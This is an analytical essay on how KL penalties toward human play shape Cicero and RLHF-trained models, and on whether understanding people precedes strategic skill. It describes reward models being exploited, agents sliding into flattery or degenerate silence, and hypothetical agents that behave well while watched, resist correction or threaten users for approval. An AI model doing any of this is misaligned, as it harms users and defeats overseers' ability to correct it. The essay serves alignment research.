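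The formula alone can't settle whether the term weighted by λ is a preference or a correction for error, since the same sum can express either. But a correction should shrink as the estimates improve, whereas λ would stay at 0.003 even if the value network were perfect, and Cicero would still give up points to play like a person. If the adjustment for uncertain positions does apply to Cicero's own choice, the term would behave a little more like a correction. The designers present the term as a way to keep Cicero consistent with its conversations, not as a way to improve its estimates, which also fits a preference better.

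An experiment could show how much the term contributes to winning, but the designers' published tests don't isolate its effect. In the closest one, they stopped Cicero from sending messages and replaced the anchor with a model that ignores conversations, but this changed both Cicero's predictions of other players and its own choice.

The objective Cicero uses to choose moves includes conformity, with a small weight, though the designers' reward does not. The conformity is to descriptive norms, meaning whatever people usually do after a similar conversation. If 70% of people broke a certain kind of promise in the last turn, the term would favor breaking it, by about 0.0025, whereas a person who valued promises wouldn't become more willing to break one on learning that most people do.

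### Removing the penalty

Four thought experiments help distinguish these possibilities. The simplest sets λ to zero in Cicero's own choice and leaves everything else unchanged.

Without the penalty term, Cicero would predict people just as well, consider the same shortlist and write in the same style. Most of its orders would probably stay the same. In the earlier example where Cicero seizes Belgium after its French ally leaves, the gain is 0.03 and the penalty is 0.009, so it would attack either way. Its behavior would change in close decisions, where it would break a promise for a gain of 0.005, or even 0.0001.

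Those close decisions show that the term had an effect that expected score didn't have. They also suggest that little of Cicero's ability to work with people depends on the term. This fits BRBot's good results, since BRBot was trained without such a term for its own actions.

### Copies instead of people

Suppose the six other players are all copies of Cicero. If Cicero followed human norms only to coordinate with people, it would have less reason to follow them in this game. A flexible strategist might look for moves that a copy would understand but a human ally would not.

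Cicero wouldn't look for inhuman ways of playing, even if they scored better among copies of itself. Its anchor to human play is fixed, so it would go on writing English and favoring human openings. Researchers have run many games among copies of Cicero, but these can't settle whether human norms entered its goals, because human-like play is useful there too. Each copy predicts that the others will behave somewhat like people, so a copy that suddenly played differently would confuse its allies. Cases where an inhuman move scored better even after accounting for the other copies' expectations would be more revealing, because Cicero would still give up some score, up to a limit, to play the human move.

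This persistence is closer to the thermostat's than to a persistent aim. Suppose Cicero has two options with the same expected score, and people choose both equally often. The first leads to a position where its best move next turn will be ordinary, and the second to one where its best move will be very unusual. An agent that aimed to live by human norms would choose the first. Cicero rates the two equally, because the penalty applies only to the current turn and the value network counts only points.

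Winning points is one of Cicero's persistent aims, but conforming to human play is not. Cicero will give up a center now for a better position later, because its value network estimates how the game will end. It changes its plans when an ally turns hostile, and if one way of gaining points fails, it looks for another.

### An anchor without betrayal

Suppose next that the designers had trained the anchor only on players who never betrayed anyone. Cicero would become more faithful, for several reasons. It would predict that others would keep their word, so it would leave its borders open, and real opponents would take advantage of it. Few betrayals would reach its shortlist of moves, and its own betrayals would be penalized more heavily.

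To isolate the effect on Cicero's goals, the designers would have to use the faithful players for the term in Cicero's own choice of action and ordinary players everywhere else. Like an honest person who isn't naive, Cicero would then allow for betrayal by others, but its goals would still discourage it from betraying them.

Even so, the reluctance would be weak. In the Belgium example the attack gains 0.03, so at λ = 0.003 Cicero would still attack unless the anchor made keeping its word more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as attacking. A network trained on a limited number of games may not give probabilities that small, even for something the players in those games never did. The designers would probably need to raise λ as well. At λ = 0.03, a ratio above $e$, about 2.7, would prevent the attack, but Cicero would also copy the players' ordinary habits and mistakes much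 more closely.

The experiment shows that the regularization term can encode different norms, depending on whose games the designers choose. Modelling people accurately gives the designers norms to put in the term, but they must still decide which people to choose and how much weight to give them.

### Rewarding an ally's survival

The last change alters the score but not the human data. Suppose the designers add to the score half the probability that France survives to the end of the game, and retrain the value network to estimate the new total. If attacking Belgium lowers France's chance of survival from 90% to 80%, Cicero loses 0.05 from the added term. That is more than the 0.03 it gains from the attack, so it keeps its word.

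Cicero would also do things the penalty could never make it do. It might move a fleet to protect Brest two turns before England could attack, although France hadn't asked and few people would do so. If England found another route, Cicero would look for another defence. France's survival would be a persistent aim as well as part of the designers' reward and the choice objective.

Defining this reward takes no human data, yet the result looks more like loyalty than anything in the real Cicero. It would still fall short of what people expect from an ally. Cicero might lie to France to keep its army at home, since honesty isn't rewarded. It might also take all but one of France's centers, because a player with one center still counts as surviving. People's idea of loyalty includes much that a designer would leave out of a formula like this, and records of human play contain some of it. An agent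 that combined this reward with those records would have to use the human data for more than Cicero does.

### Goals inside a single network

One objection is that Cicero is a special case. Engineers built it from separate parts and wrote its choice objective by hand, so it more or less has what *Two notions of a goal* calls a "goal box", a place to write a goal in. More general AI systems often consist of one large network in which training shapes knowledge and motivation together. The paper points out that nobody can simply write a goal into such a system, because it has no goal box.

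Researchers disagree about how a trained network's goals relate to its reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, describes a dispute between the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and the writer gwern. Turner argues that reward generally doesn't become what a trained agent pursues, while gwern argues that it does for a broad range of learning methods. *Two notions of a goal* takes a middle position, in which agents learn to pursue particular states while reward remains the measure by which they learn. Most of this dispute doesn't apply to Cicero, because its planner explicitly compares expected scores each time it acts.

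A network's behaviour doesn't easily settle the question either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model agent had to reach a goal on grids of different sizes. It chose the best move less often when it was further from the goal, and it did worse on larger grids with more obstacles. Someone who saw only the difficult grids might conclude that it was barely pursuing the goal, when it may simply have had trouble finding the way.

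*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Applied to keeping promises in Diplomacy, the measure would show whether an agent breaks its word because it mixes up its orders or for some other reason. It wouldn't distinguish an agent that values promises from one that keeps them for strategic reasons, since both could score 1.

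Cicero is weak evidence about which goals a single network would tend to learn. But it is a counterexample to the stronger claim, made in some arguments about AI, that an agent which models people well enough to cooperate with them must come to share their norms. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even one that engineers built by hand. Cicero's predictions and its preference for human-like play use the same anchor, yet setting one λ to zero would remove the preference and leave the predictions intact. Engineers had to add the preference separately, although modelling human norms made this very easy.

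Modelling human norms and adopting them as goals may be much harder to separate in a single network. For example, an engineer couldn't switch off the penalty for unusual driving after the self-driving agents had been trained with it. A pure imitator is an even clearer case, since its prediction of what a person would do is also its decision. Cicero's language model also learned by imitation, and when Cicero reassured England while preparing an attack with Germany, no formula showed the purpose of the reassurance.

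Researchers could still apply the same kinds of test to a network whose goals they can't read. They could offer it increasing gains for breaking a promise and record the gain at which it does so. If it gave up a 95% habit once the gain passed 0.009, its behaviour would match Cicero's. They could check the method on Cicero first, since the correct answer is known. They would also have to vary whether the other players could find out, because an agent that kept its promises only to protect its reputation would have a similar threshold until it was sure nobody would notice.

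## Whether a human anchor holds when optimization gets stronger

If an order gained about 4% of the total score, Cicero would give it even if only one person in a million would. A more capable planner would find such gains more often, but the penalty for taking them would stay the same. Diplomacy can't show how much harm this might do, because the worst outcome is a lost game. Developers of language models use almost the same penalty, and researchers have studied closely how it can fail in those models.

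### The same penalty in language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they typically add a KL penalty because the language model might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The training objective is piKL's with the reward in place of the expected score, though papers on language models usually write β for λ.

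The anchor is usually a copy of the model after developers have trained it to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that it can also be an earlier version from reinforcement learning. The anchor learned largely from human writing, but unlike the anchor in Diplomacy, it is not a pure model of human behaviour.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain the penalty's effect in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the best policy is to write the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward matches people's preferences perfectly. Such a policy would answer every request for a poem with the same poem, which people don't want. With the penalty, the best policy has the form of piKL's solution for fixed opponents, $\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, where $\pi_0(x)$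 is the anchor's probability for a text $x$ and $r(x)$ is the text's reward. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The anchor is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller λ gives the evidence more weight. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for agents that act over many steps.

Suppose the anchor gives a flattering answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery 1 point above the alternatives. The trained model flatters 2.7% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.6% of the time at λ = 0.1. The higher rate is what the developers wanted if people really do prefer the flattering answer that much, but the model would flatter just as often if the reward model had overrated flattery.

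The Bayesian interpretation explains why models trained this way stay fluent and varied, but it assumes the reward is reliable evidence of what people want. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy and that language models can exploit its errors.

### The price of a rare action

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the anchor gives an action a one-in-a-million chance and the agent takes it every time, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. At λ = 0.1, the agent would do this for any gain above 1.38 points.

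The agent incurs this penalty only once. Suppose a language model opens a conversation by claiming to work for the user's bank, which the anchor would almost never do. After that, the anchor would probably continue in the same role, because it learned to continue texts consistently, so the rest of the fraud adds little to the divergence. Over a conversation of 1,000 words, 13.8 nats averages 0.014 per word, which makes the agent look very close to its anchor.

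If an anchor assigned the false claim a probability of one in $10^{100}$, the penalty for making it would be 230 nats. The protection therefore depends on how little probability a learned anchor assigns to things people would never do.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping an agent close to even an ideal imitator of humans leaves it too free to act dangerously. Their imitator starts with every rule for human behaviour that a computer could follow, giving more weight to rules that a shorter program can express. It then updates these weights by observing people whom the designers trust to avoid certain bad outcomes. The agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1, with a limit on its total divergence from the imitator over its lifetime. They also assume, citing earlier work, that a policy with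 nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get that much reward is to take control of the reward signal.

Once something simple and unprecedented happens, a policy with nearly the highest reward provably fits within a fairly small divergence budget. The proof adds an exception to an ordinary rule. In Diplomacy, suppose no recorded game has a Turkish army in London in 1902. Take any rule that predicts human play well, and add "but once Turkey has an army in London in 1902, play whatever scores best". The longer rule fits every recorded game as well as the original, so the imitator can give it less weight only because it is longer. If the exception takes 20 bits of program, the longer rule keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and following it uses about 13.9 nats of the agent's divergence budget, even if no human player has ever behaved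 that way.

More data helps surprisingly little. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could behave well until an event that has never happened before occurs.

Part of the trouble is that KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose people never commit a certain act, and the imitator assigns it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The imitator is still an excellent model of people, but an agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from people, because the agent sometimes does what they never do.

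To test the idea, the researchers had Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text, play a student. The agent played a teacher, with Mixtral as its anchor. The teacher's reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for positive sentiment in each of the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

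With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also replied with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5, and many empty replies fit in one conversation. The agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. It used much of its 20-nat budget on the first few silences, after which the original Mixtral also predicted more silence. The agents with 10 nats stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the original Mixtral's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% of those with the 10-nat agents.

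With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that happens in only about one in 22,000 conversations under the anchor. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. When they made conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, silences stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, so a low average divergence per word is not reassuring.

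A silent teacher is a mild failure. The experiment only partly supports the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the researchers say they did not confirm that high-reward policies tend to be simple. The theorem shows only that a dangerous policy fits within the budget. Today's training methods may never find such a policy, but a more capable optimizer would be more likely to.

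### Rare but enormous errors in the reward

The penalty can also fail when the model of people is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into the true value of an answer and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, while in a *light-tailed* one it falls at least exponentially.

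Suppose the anchor produces an error larger than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed). An agent can raise its average reward by about 10 points or more by increasing the probability of such errors to $10/t$. This requires the following divergence from the anchor:

| Size of error, $t$ | How often the agent exploits it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
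|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of answers | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% of answers | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% of answers | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the agent does best by exploiting larger errors less often. It can gain any amount of extra reward while barely diverging from the anchor, and nearly all its answers remain ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. They also prove that if the true value is light-tailed, it approaches the anchor's level as the divergence shrinks, so the extra reward brings no real improvement.

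The result is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But the researchers say real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its errors on answers that are worse because of their length.

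The researchers tested two open reward models. Both scored 30,000 random texts, and one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This failure therefore didn't look like a practical danger for these models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

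A reward with an upper and lower limit prevents the failure. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so Cicero can't fail this way. Cohen and colleagues' argument still applies, because their reward also lies between 0 and 1. But some tasks need extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its reward were limited.

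### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is a larger λ. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* shows that an agent's divergence from the human anchor is at most roughly the maximum reward divided by λ. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the penalty for always taking an action to which the anchor gives a one-in-a-million probability exceeds the maximum reward once λ is above 1/13.8, or about 0.07. But piKL scored less than half as much among imitators at λ = 0.1 as it did at 0.001, so a λ large enough to give this protection would have made it a much weaker player.

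Cohen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They first tried a fixed penalty for each token, but once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful, so they switched to a hard budget.

A stronger penalty may also only slow the damage. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene until it reached a given viewpoint. Its success rate fell from 24.8% before reinforcement learning to 9.4% with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 and 15.0% with λ = 0.05. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly reports that, in earlier work on RLHF, an explicit penalty led to higher scores from the flawed reward model than early stopping did at the same divergence, but no more of what people actually wanted.

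A larger λ also preserves the anchor's own faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that with a KL penalty, a well-trained model has to give up some of its total return to make bad outputs rarer. In Diplomacy, a strong anchor would keep an agent betraying others as often as people usually do.

Another remedy is to anchor the agent to a policy that designers can trust in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three models put the chance of some action at 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero, and an agent held to any finite divergence from the imitator cannot take that action. These lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent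 asks a human for help with the remainder. With high probability, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted person.

The agent would ask for help less and less often, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the researchers couldn't test it. They also accept that the approach might limit what a superhuman agent could achieve. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) takes the opposite approach, weakening the penalty wherever the pretrained model is unsure. A model has most to learn in unfamiliar situations, but its anchor is also least reliable there. On addition problems with numbers longer than those in training, the weaker penalty worked better than the standard one because the model explored more.

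A third proposal penalizes unusual situations instead of unusual actions. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a penalty on actions can be ineffective and suggested comparing the states that the agent and the anchor visit. A penalty on actions counts a rare action only once, whatever follows from it. If a single odd order in Diplomacy led to ten turns in positions that people never reach, a penalty on states would count all ten. But if the comparison uses KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues' result still applies, because an agent can visit a state with very high reward on rare occasions while adding almost nothing to the divergence.

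### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have had to decide whether to keep the KL penalty. They train these models largely with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Many use the GRPO algorithm, which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO originally included a KL penalty.

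*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model that kept the penalty at λ = 0.001. If a correct answer earned 1 point, the penalty for always taking an action to which the anchor gives a one-in-a-million probability would be about 0.014 points. The developers also replaced the anchor with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its anchor periodically. Updating the anchor steadies training, but after several updates the penalty no longer measures how far the model has drifted from where it started.

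Two months after DeepSeek-R1, *DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty entirely, reasoning that a model learning to write long chains of thought moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction serves no purpose. By the end of that year, *Olmo 3* (2025) described removing the penalty as common practice. It did so to allow less restricted updates, and reported that this caused neither instability nor over-optimization of the reward. *Learning When to Think* (2026) dropped the penalty to teach a model to answer quickly or cut its reasoning short. The original model rarely did either, so an anchor to it would have hindered that training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because its developers' two GPUs didn't have enough memory for a second copy of the model.

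Other developers kept the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) includes it in a recipe for mathematical reasoning, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model for scientific peer review, sets its weight λ to 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength by subject and notes that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. It also corrects how GRPO estimates the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the common estimation method pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction compared with the true KL penalty, so a recipe's stated λ may not reflect exactly how strong its anchor was.

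Comparisons with and without the penalty give mixed results. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 53.4% on mathematics tests with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025), which trained a model on text and images, found that removing the penalty sped up learning at first, but reasoning later declined as the model forgot earlier knowledge. The model with the penalty did better on general tests. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and even λ = 0.0001 prevented this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reported collapse when rewards were sparse, but its penalty kept the model near its own recent version. These results show that a penalty can steady training, but a tiny λ or a moving anchor may do this without keeping the model close to human behaviour.

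A model may stay fairly close to its starting point even without the explicit term. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that each update of a common type of reinforcement learning changes the policy only a little, and cites other work suggesting that the final policy stays close too. Small updates can still add up, as they did for the Diplomacy agent that started from human play and drifted away from it during self-play.

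Automatic checks also remove one reason for the anchor, because they don't have a learned reward model's errors. But they can have their own errors. In the visual-spatial study, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. When the researchers began rewarding length, the model added more empty sections to some answers.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) suggests that training with such checks may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning that earns rewards, without creating a general drive for power. It studied successive versions of an Olmo 3 model, whose developers had dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. The paper partly attributes the result to an earlier training stage based on human-style preferences, which does have an anchor. If that is right, a model can lose its explicit anchor in the last stage and still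 behave acceptably, at least at current levels of capability.

These are published recipes, and the largest developers may do something different in private. In the published work, developers say they keep the anchor to stabilize training, retain abilities and protect against a flawed reward, and they weaken or remove it when it seems to slow learning or take up memory. The anchor lasted in Diplomacy because the agent's score depended on people, so a good model of them helped it win. When a mathematics checker determines the score, resembling people earns nothing. Developers who wanted an anchor for safety would therefore have to keep it even when it lowered the model's scores. Using the pessimistic imitator would mean giving up still more, since their agent would sometimes stop and wait for a person while a competitor's carried on.

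## Whether understanding people comes before strategic skill

Developers can keep an agent close to human behaviour only if they already have a model of that behaviour. With a game-playing program they can take their time, because they can always stop it and start again. A more capable system might resist correction by hiding its plans or copying itself to another computer. If it learned what people value before it could plan well enough to do this, its developers would have a chance to build those values into its goals. Otherwise, they might discover its goals too late to change them.

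Large language models seem to have learned about people first. Some researchers worry that AI systems built in a different way would not.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett separates two problems in giving an AI good goals. One is producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the other is making the AI care about maximizing that function. Barnett argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to treat both as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares said that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when ordered to fill a cauldron, was a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

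By 2023, GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett concluded that rating outcomes was easier than MIRI had suggested. He stressed that GPT-4 gave its judgments when people asked for them. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, in which case its developers couldn't use its understanding to set a goal.

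Barnett guesses that MIRI's researchers expected AI to understand language only shortly before it matched people at everything, too late for that understanding to help. In 2010, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. His colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to use language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in general scientific ability.

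Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. He thought the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it left more to get right. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine, but they wouldn't bring anyone much closer to building it. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise about prediction, and that his point was about having a function people could use.

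A short program can now use a language model to judge how good an outcome would be, so nobody has to write human values out in code. Much of the exchange concerned what MIRI had said years earlier, but whether such a program helps is the more useful question. Critics objected that a short program can also phone a stranger and ask what is good, which solves nothing. Others replied that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning throughout.

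Another participant pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. The outcome depends on whether training finds the intended goal more easily than competing goals, and better understanding doesn't guarantee that.

GPT-4 is good evidence about the order in which understanding people and strategic skill appeared in one kind of AI, but it doesn't show how long developers have between the two. Barnett also asks only that the function judge as well as an average person. That may be enough for ordinary requests but not for a strong optimizer, which would search for cases where the function is wrong.

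### The order in which the Diplomacy agents learned

DORA learned strategy without any knowledge of people, and its skill didn't bring that knowledge with it. Self-play never taught it to expect revenge.

Cicero's designers worked in the opposite order, training it on text and human games first and through self-play second. They used a fixed formula based on supply centers as the reward throughout, and nothing Cicero learned about people could change it.

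The designers' lie score was a crude version of the function Barnett describes, but they used it only to select training data. Early understanding thus made it possible to put a human norm into the reward, but they didn't do so, which is reasonable in a game that allows lying.

Cicero is only loosely comparable to a single learning system, because it used different networks for understanding and planning. Self-play never trained the language model, so it couldn't damage that network. In a single network, later training can overwrite what the network learned earlier. The agent in the DORA experiments that started from human data drifted away from human play in this way, so developers who want to rely on early understanding also have to preserve it.

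Learning from people first doesn't keep an agent's strategy within human limits either. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra describes Diplodocus playing Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. In another game it moved into an Austrian home center early, which players who can't exchange messages would often read as an act of war. Zijlstra thought Diplodocus had raised the standard of no-press play, and he used some of its ideas in his own games. He helped write the paper on Cicero, so he isn't an independent judge.

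None of these agents could resist correction. They could only give orders and send messages in a game. Their value functions estimated shares of the final score, so their plans didn't account for being switched off or retrained. These agents show that a system can have strategic skill with or without understanding people, but not whether one that understood people first would be more willing to let them change it.

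### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Sutton presented the idea in a 2025 public lecture, and Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarizes it as a move beyond learning solely from human data. If Silver and Sutton are right, more powerful AI systems might resemble DORA more than GPT-4.

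The preprint behind the lecture, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggests taking rewards from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results, energy consumption or health data. Silver and Sutton think that maximizing even one of these in a complex environment might produce broad intelligence, because it would require so many skills. To let users steer the agent, they propose a neural network that combines measurements according to the user's request. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the network might base the reward on their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's satisfaction would then help adjust the combination.

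Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes this plan at length in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but thinks the proposed rewards would make it dangerous. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward depended on the user's satisfaction, the agent could threaten the user into approving. Choosing flexibly among many rewards doesn't help if a strong optimizer could abuse all of them.

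Developers usually deal with such problems by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. At that point it might behave well while its developers are watching, so that they see no reason to change it.

Byrnes also explains why learning about people wouldn't make such an agent care about them. An agent that sees a man queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream. This is useful if it already wants ice cream, but it doesn't make the agent want to queue. Most humans feel some pull to copy others, especially people they admire. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, and says that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would give a machine those drives.

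During pretraining, by contrast, a language model that learns a person would write a certain word next also learns to write that word itself. Because today's chatbots inherit much of their behaviour from people in this way, Byrnes accepts their friendliness as some evidence that they aren't pretending. On his account, learning by imitation makes them safer, and the order of learning matters less. A reinforcement learner could study people before anything else and still treat what it learned only as information, much as Cicero's planner does with its predictions of an opponent.

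This is a serious objection to relying on the order alone. Byrnes's more specific forecast, that such an agent would almost certainly be hiding a willingness to turn on people, is harder to assess because it depends on the agent having long-term goals and a reward that fails in the ways he describes. DORA was indifferent to people, but it knew nothing about them and had no goals outside the game. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, and Silver, in a podcast Byrnes quotes, says that getting this right will take an enormous amount of research.

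In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that the old problem of literal-minded goals will return because developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. But code can call a language model, so developers could combine the two. They would then have to ensure that the agent did what people wanted instead of finding outcomes that the language model overrated.

### Whether the market would preserve the order

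A more hopeful argument is based on commercial incentives. An AI assistant that misunderstands its customers won't sell, so developers will keep teaching their systems about people early on. By the time a system can plan well enough to resist correction, it will know what people want, and its developers will have used that knowledge to set its goals.

The argument is reasonable for assistants, but a company can also make money from a system that rarely deals with people. The company might want to reduce a factory's energy use or design a better chip, and it could measure the results without asking for anyone's opinion. DORA beat strong human players at two-player Diplomacy, where it had no allies to understand. Companies already try to increase several of the rewards that Silver and Sutton list, such as profit, sales and likes.

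Customers also see only the finished product, so a company could train a strategist first and teach it to talk to people just before release. The main reason not to is that training would cost more without the head start a model gets from plentiful human text. *DipLLM* gives a small example of this head start. It trained a general language model and DipNet, an older imitation policy, on the same Diplomacy data. DipNet did better at first because it already knew the game, but the language model overtook it after 100 games and led by 6.7 percentage points after 500. Part of the difference may come from size, since DipNet has only 0.3 billion parameters. Text may lose this advantage if learning from experience becomes cheap enough.

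The need to cooperate also gives an agent an incentive to behave well only when doing so benefits it. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent that benefits from following norms in 95% of situations will follow them in the other 5%. A company that tests its product mostly in ordinary use will learn little about how the product behaves in that 5%.

Finally, developers have to make the goal refer to what the system understands. Suppose a company rewards a sales agent for each customer who renews a subscription. The better the agent understands people, the more renewals it will get, including from customers who would be better off cancelling. The company could instead base the reward on customers' considered judgment of the service, but the market won't always favor that.

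Commercial pressure therefore makes it likely that many systems will learn about people early. Barnett's optimism also depends on developers using that knowledge when they set the systems' goals, and commercial pressure gives them less reason to do that.

### Language models that choose their own moves

Cicero's language model wrote messages, while a separate planner chose the moves. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the language model makes the decisions itself. A program describes the board to it in words, lists the legal orders and passes on the other players' messages. The model negotiates, keeps a private diary, rates its relationship with each power from enemy to ally, and writes its orders.

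For the main comparison, the researchers had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended by the in-game year 1925 at the latest. Models earned points for how long France survived and how many centers it held, plus a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and the weakest model, Gemma-3-12B, 29.4. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

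These models had learned from human text before anyone asked them to play Diplomacy, and some of their weakness came from how the task was presented. Mistral-Small at first ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. This fell to 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, telling the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Neither model had any further training. This supports Barnett's view that developers can now give instructions in ordinary language, but aggressive instructions work too.

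The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
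| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The models may have broken the promises that were most disadvantageous to keep, as the researchers suggest, but a simpler explanation is that they often made mistakes. A promise to support a unit requires a precise order, and the paper notes that the models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong. A player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. A player that tried to keep its promises but often made mistakes would therefore produce much the same pattern.

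Clumsiness explains less of the difference between models. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke promises to join an attack about equally often, but Kimi-K2 broke promises not to attack more than twice as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash did. Breaking a promise not to attack usually takes a deliberate move, so this difference may reflect a more aggressive strategy. The figures are uncertain because, in a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o's repeated judgments agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

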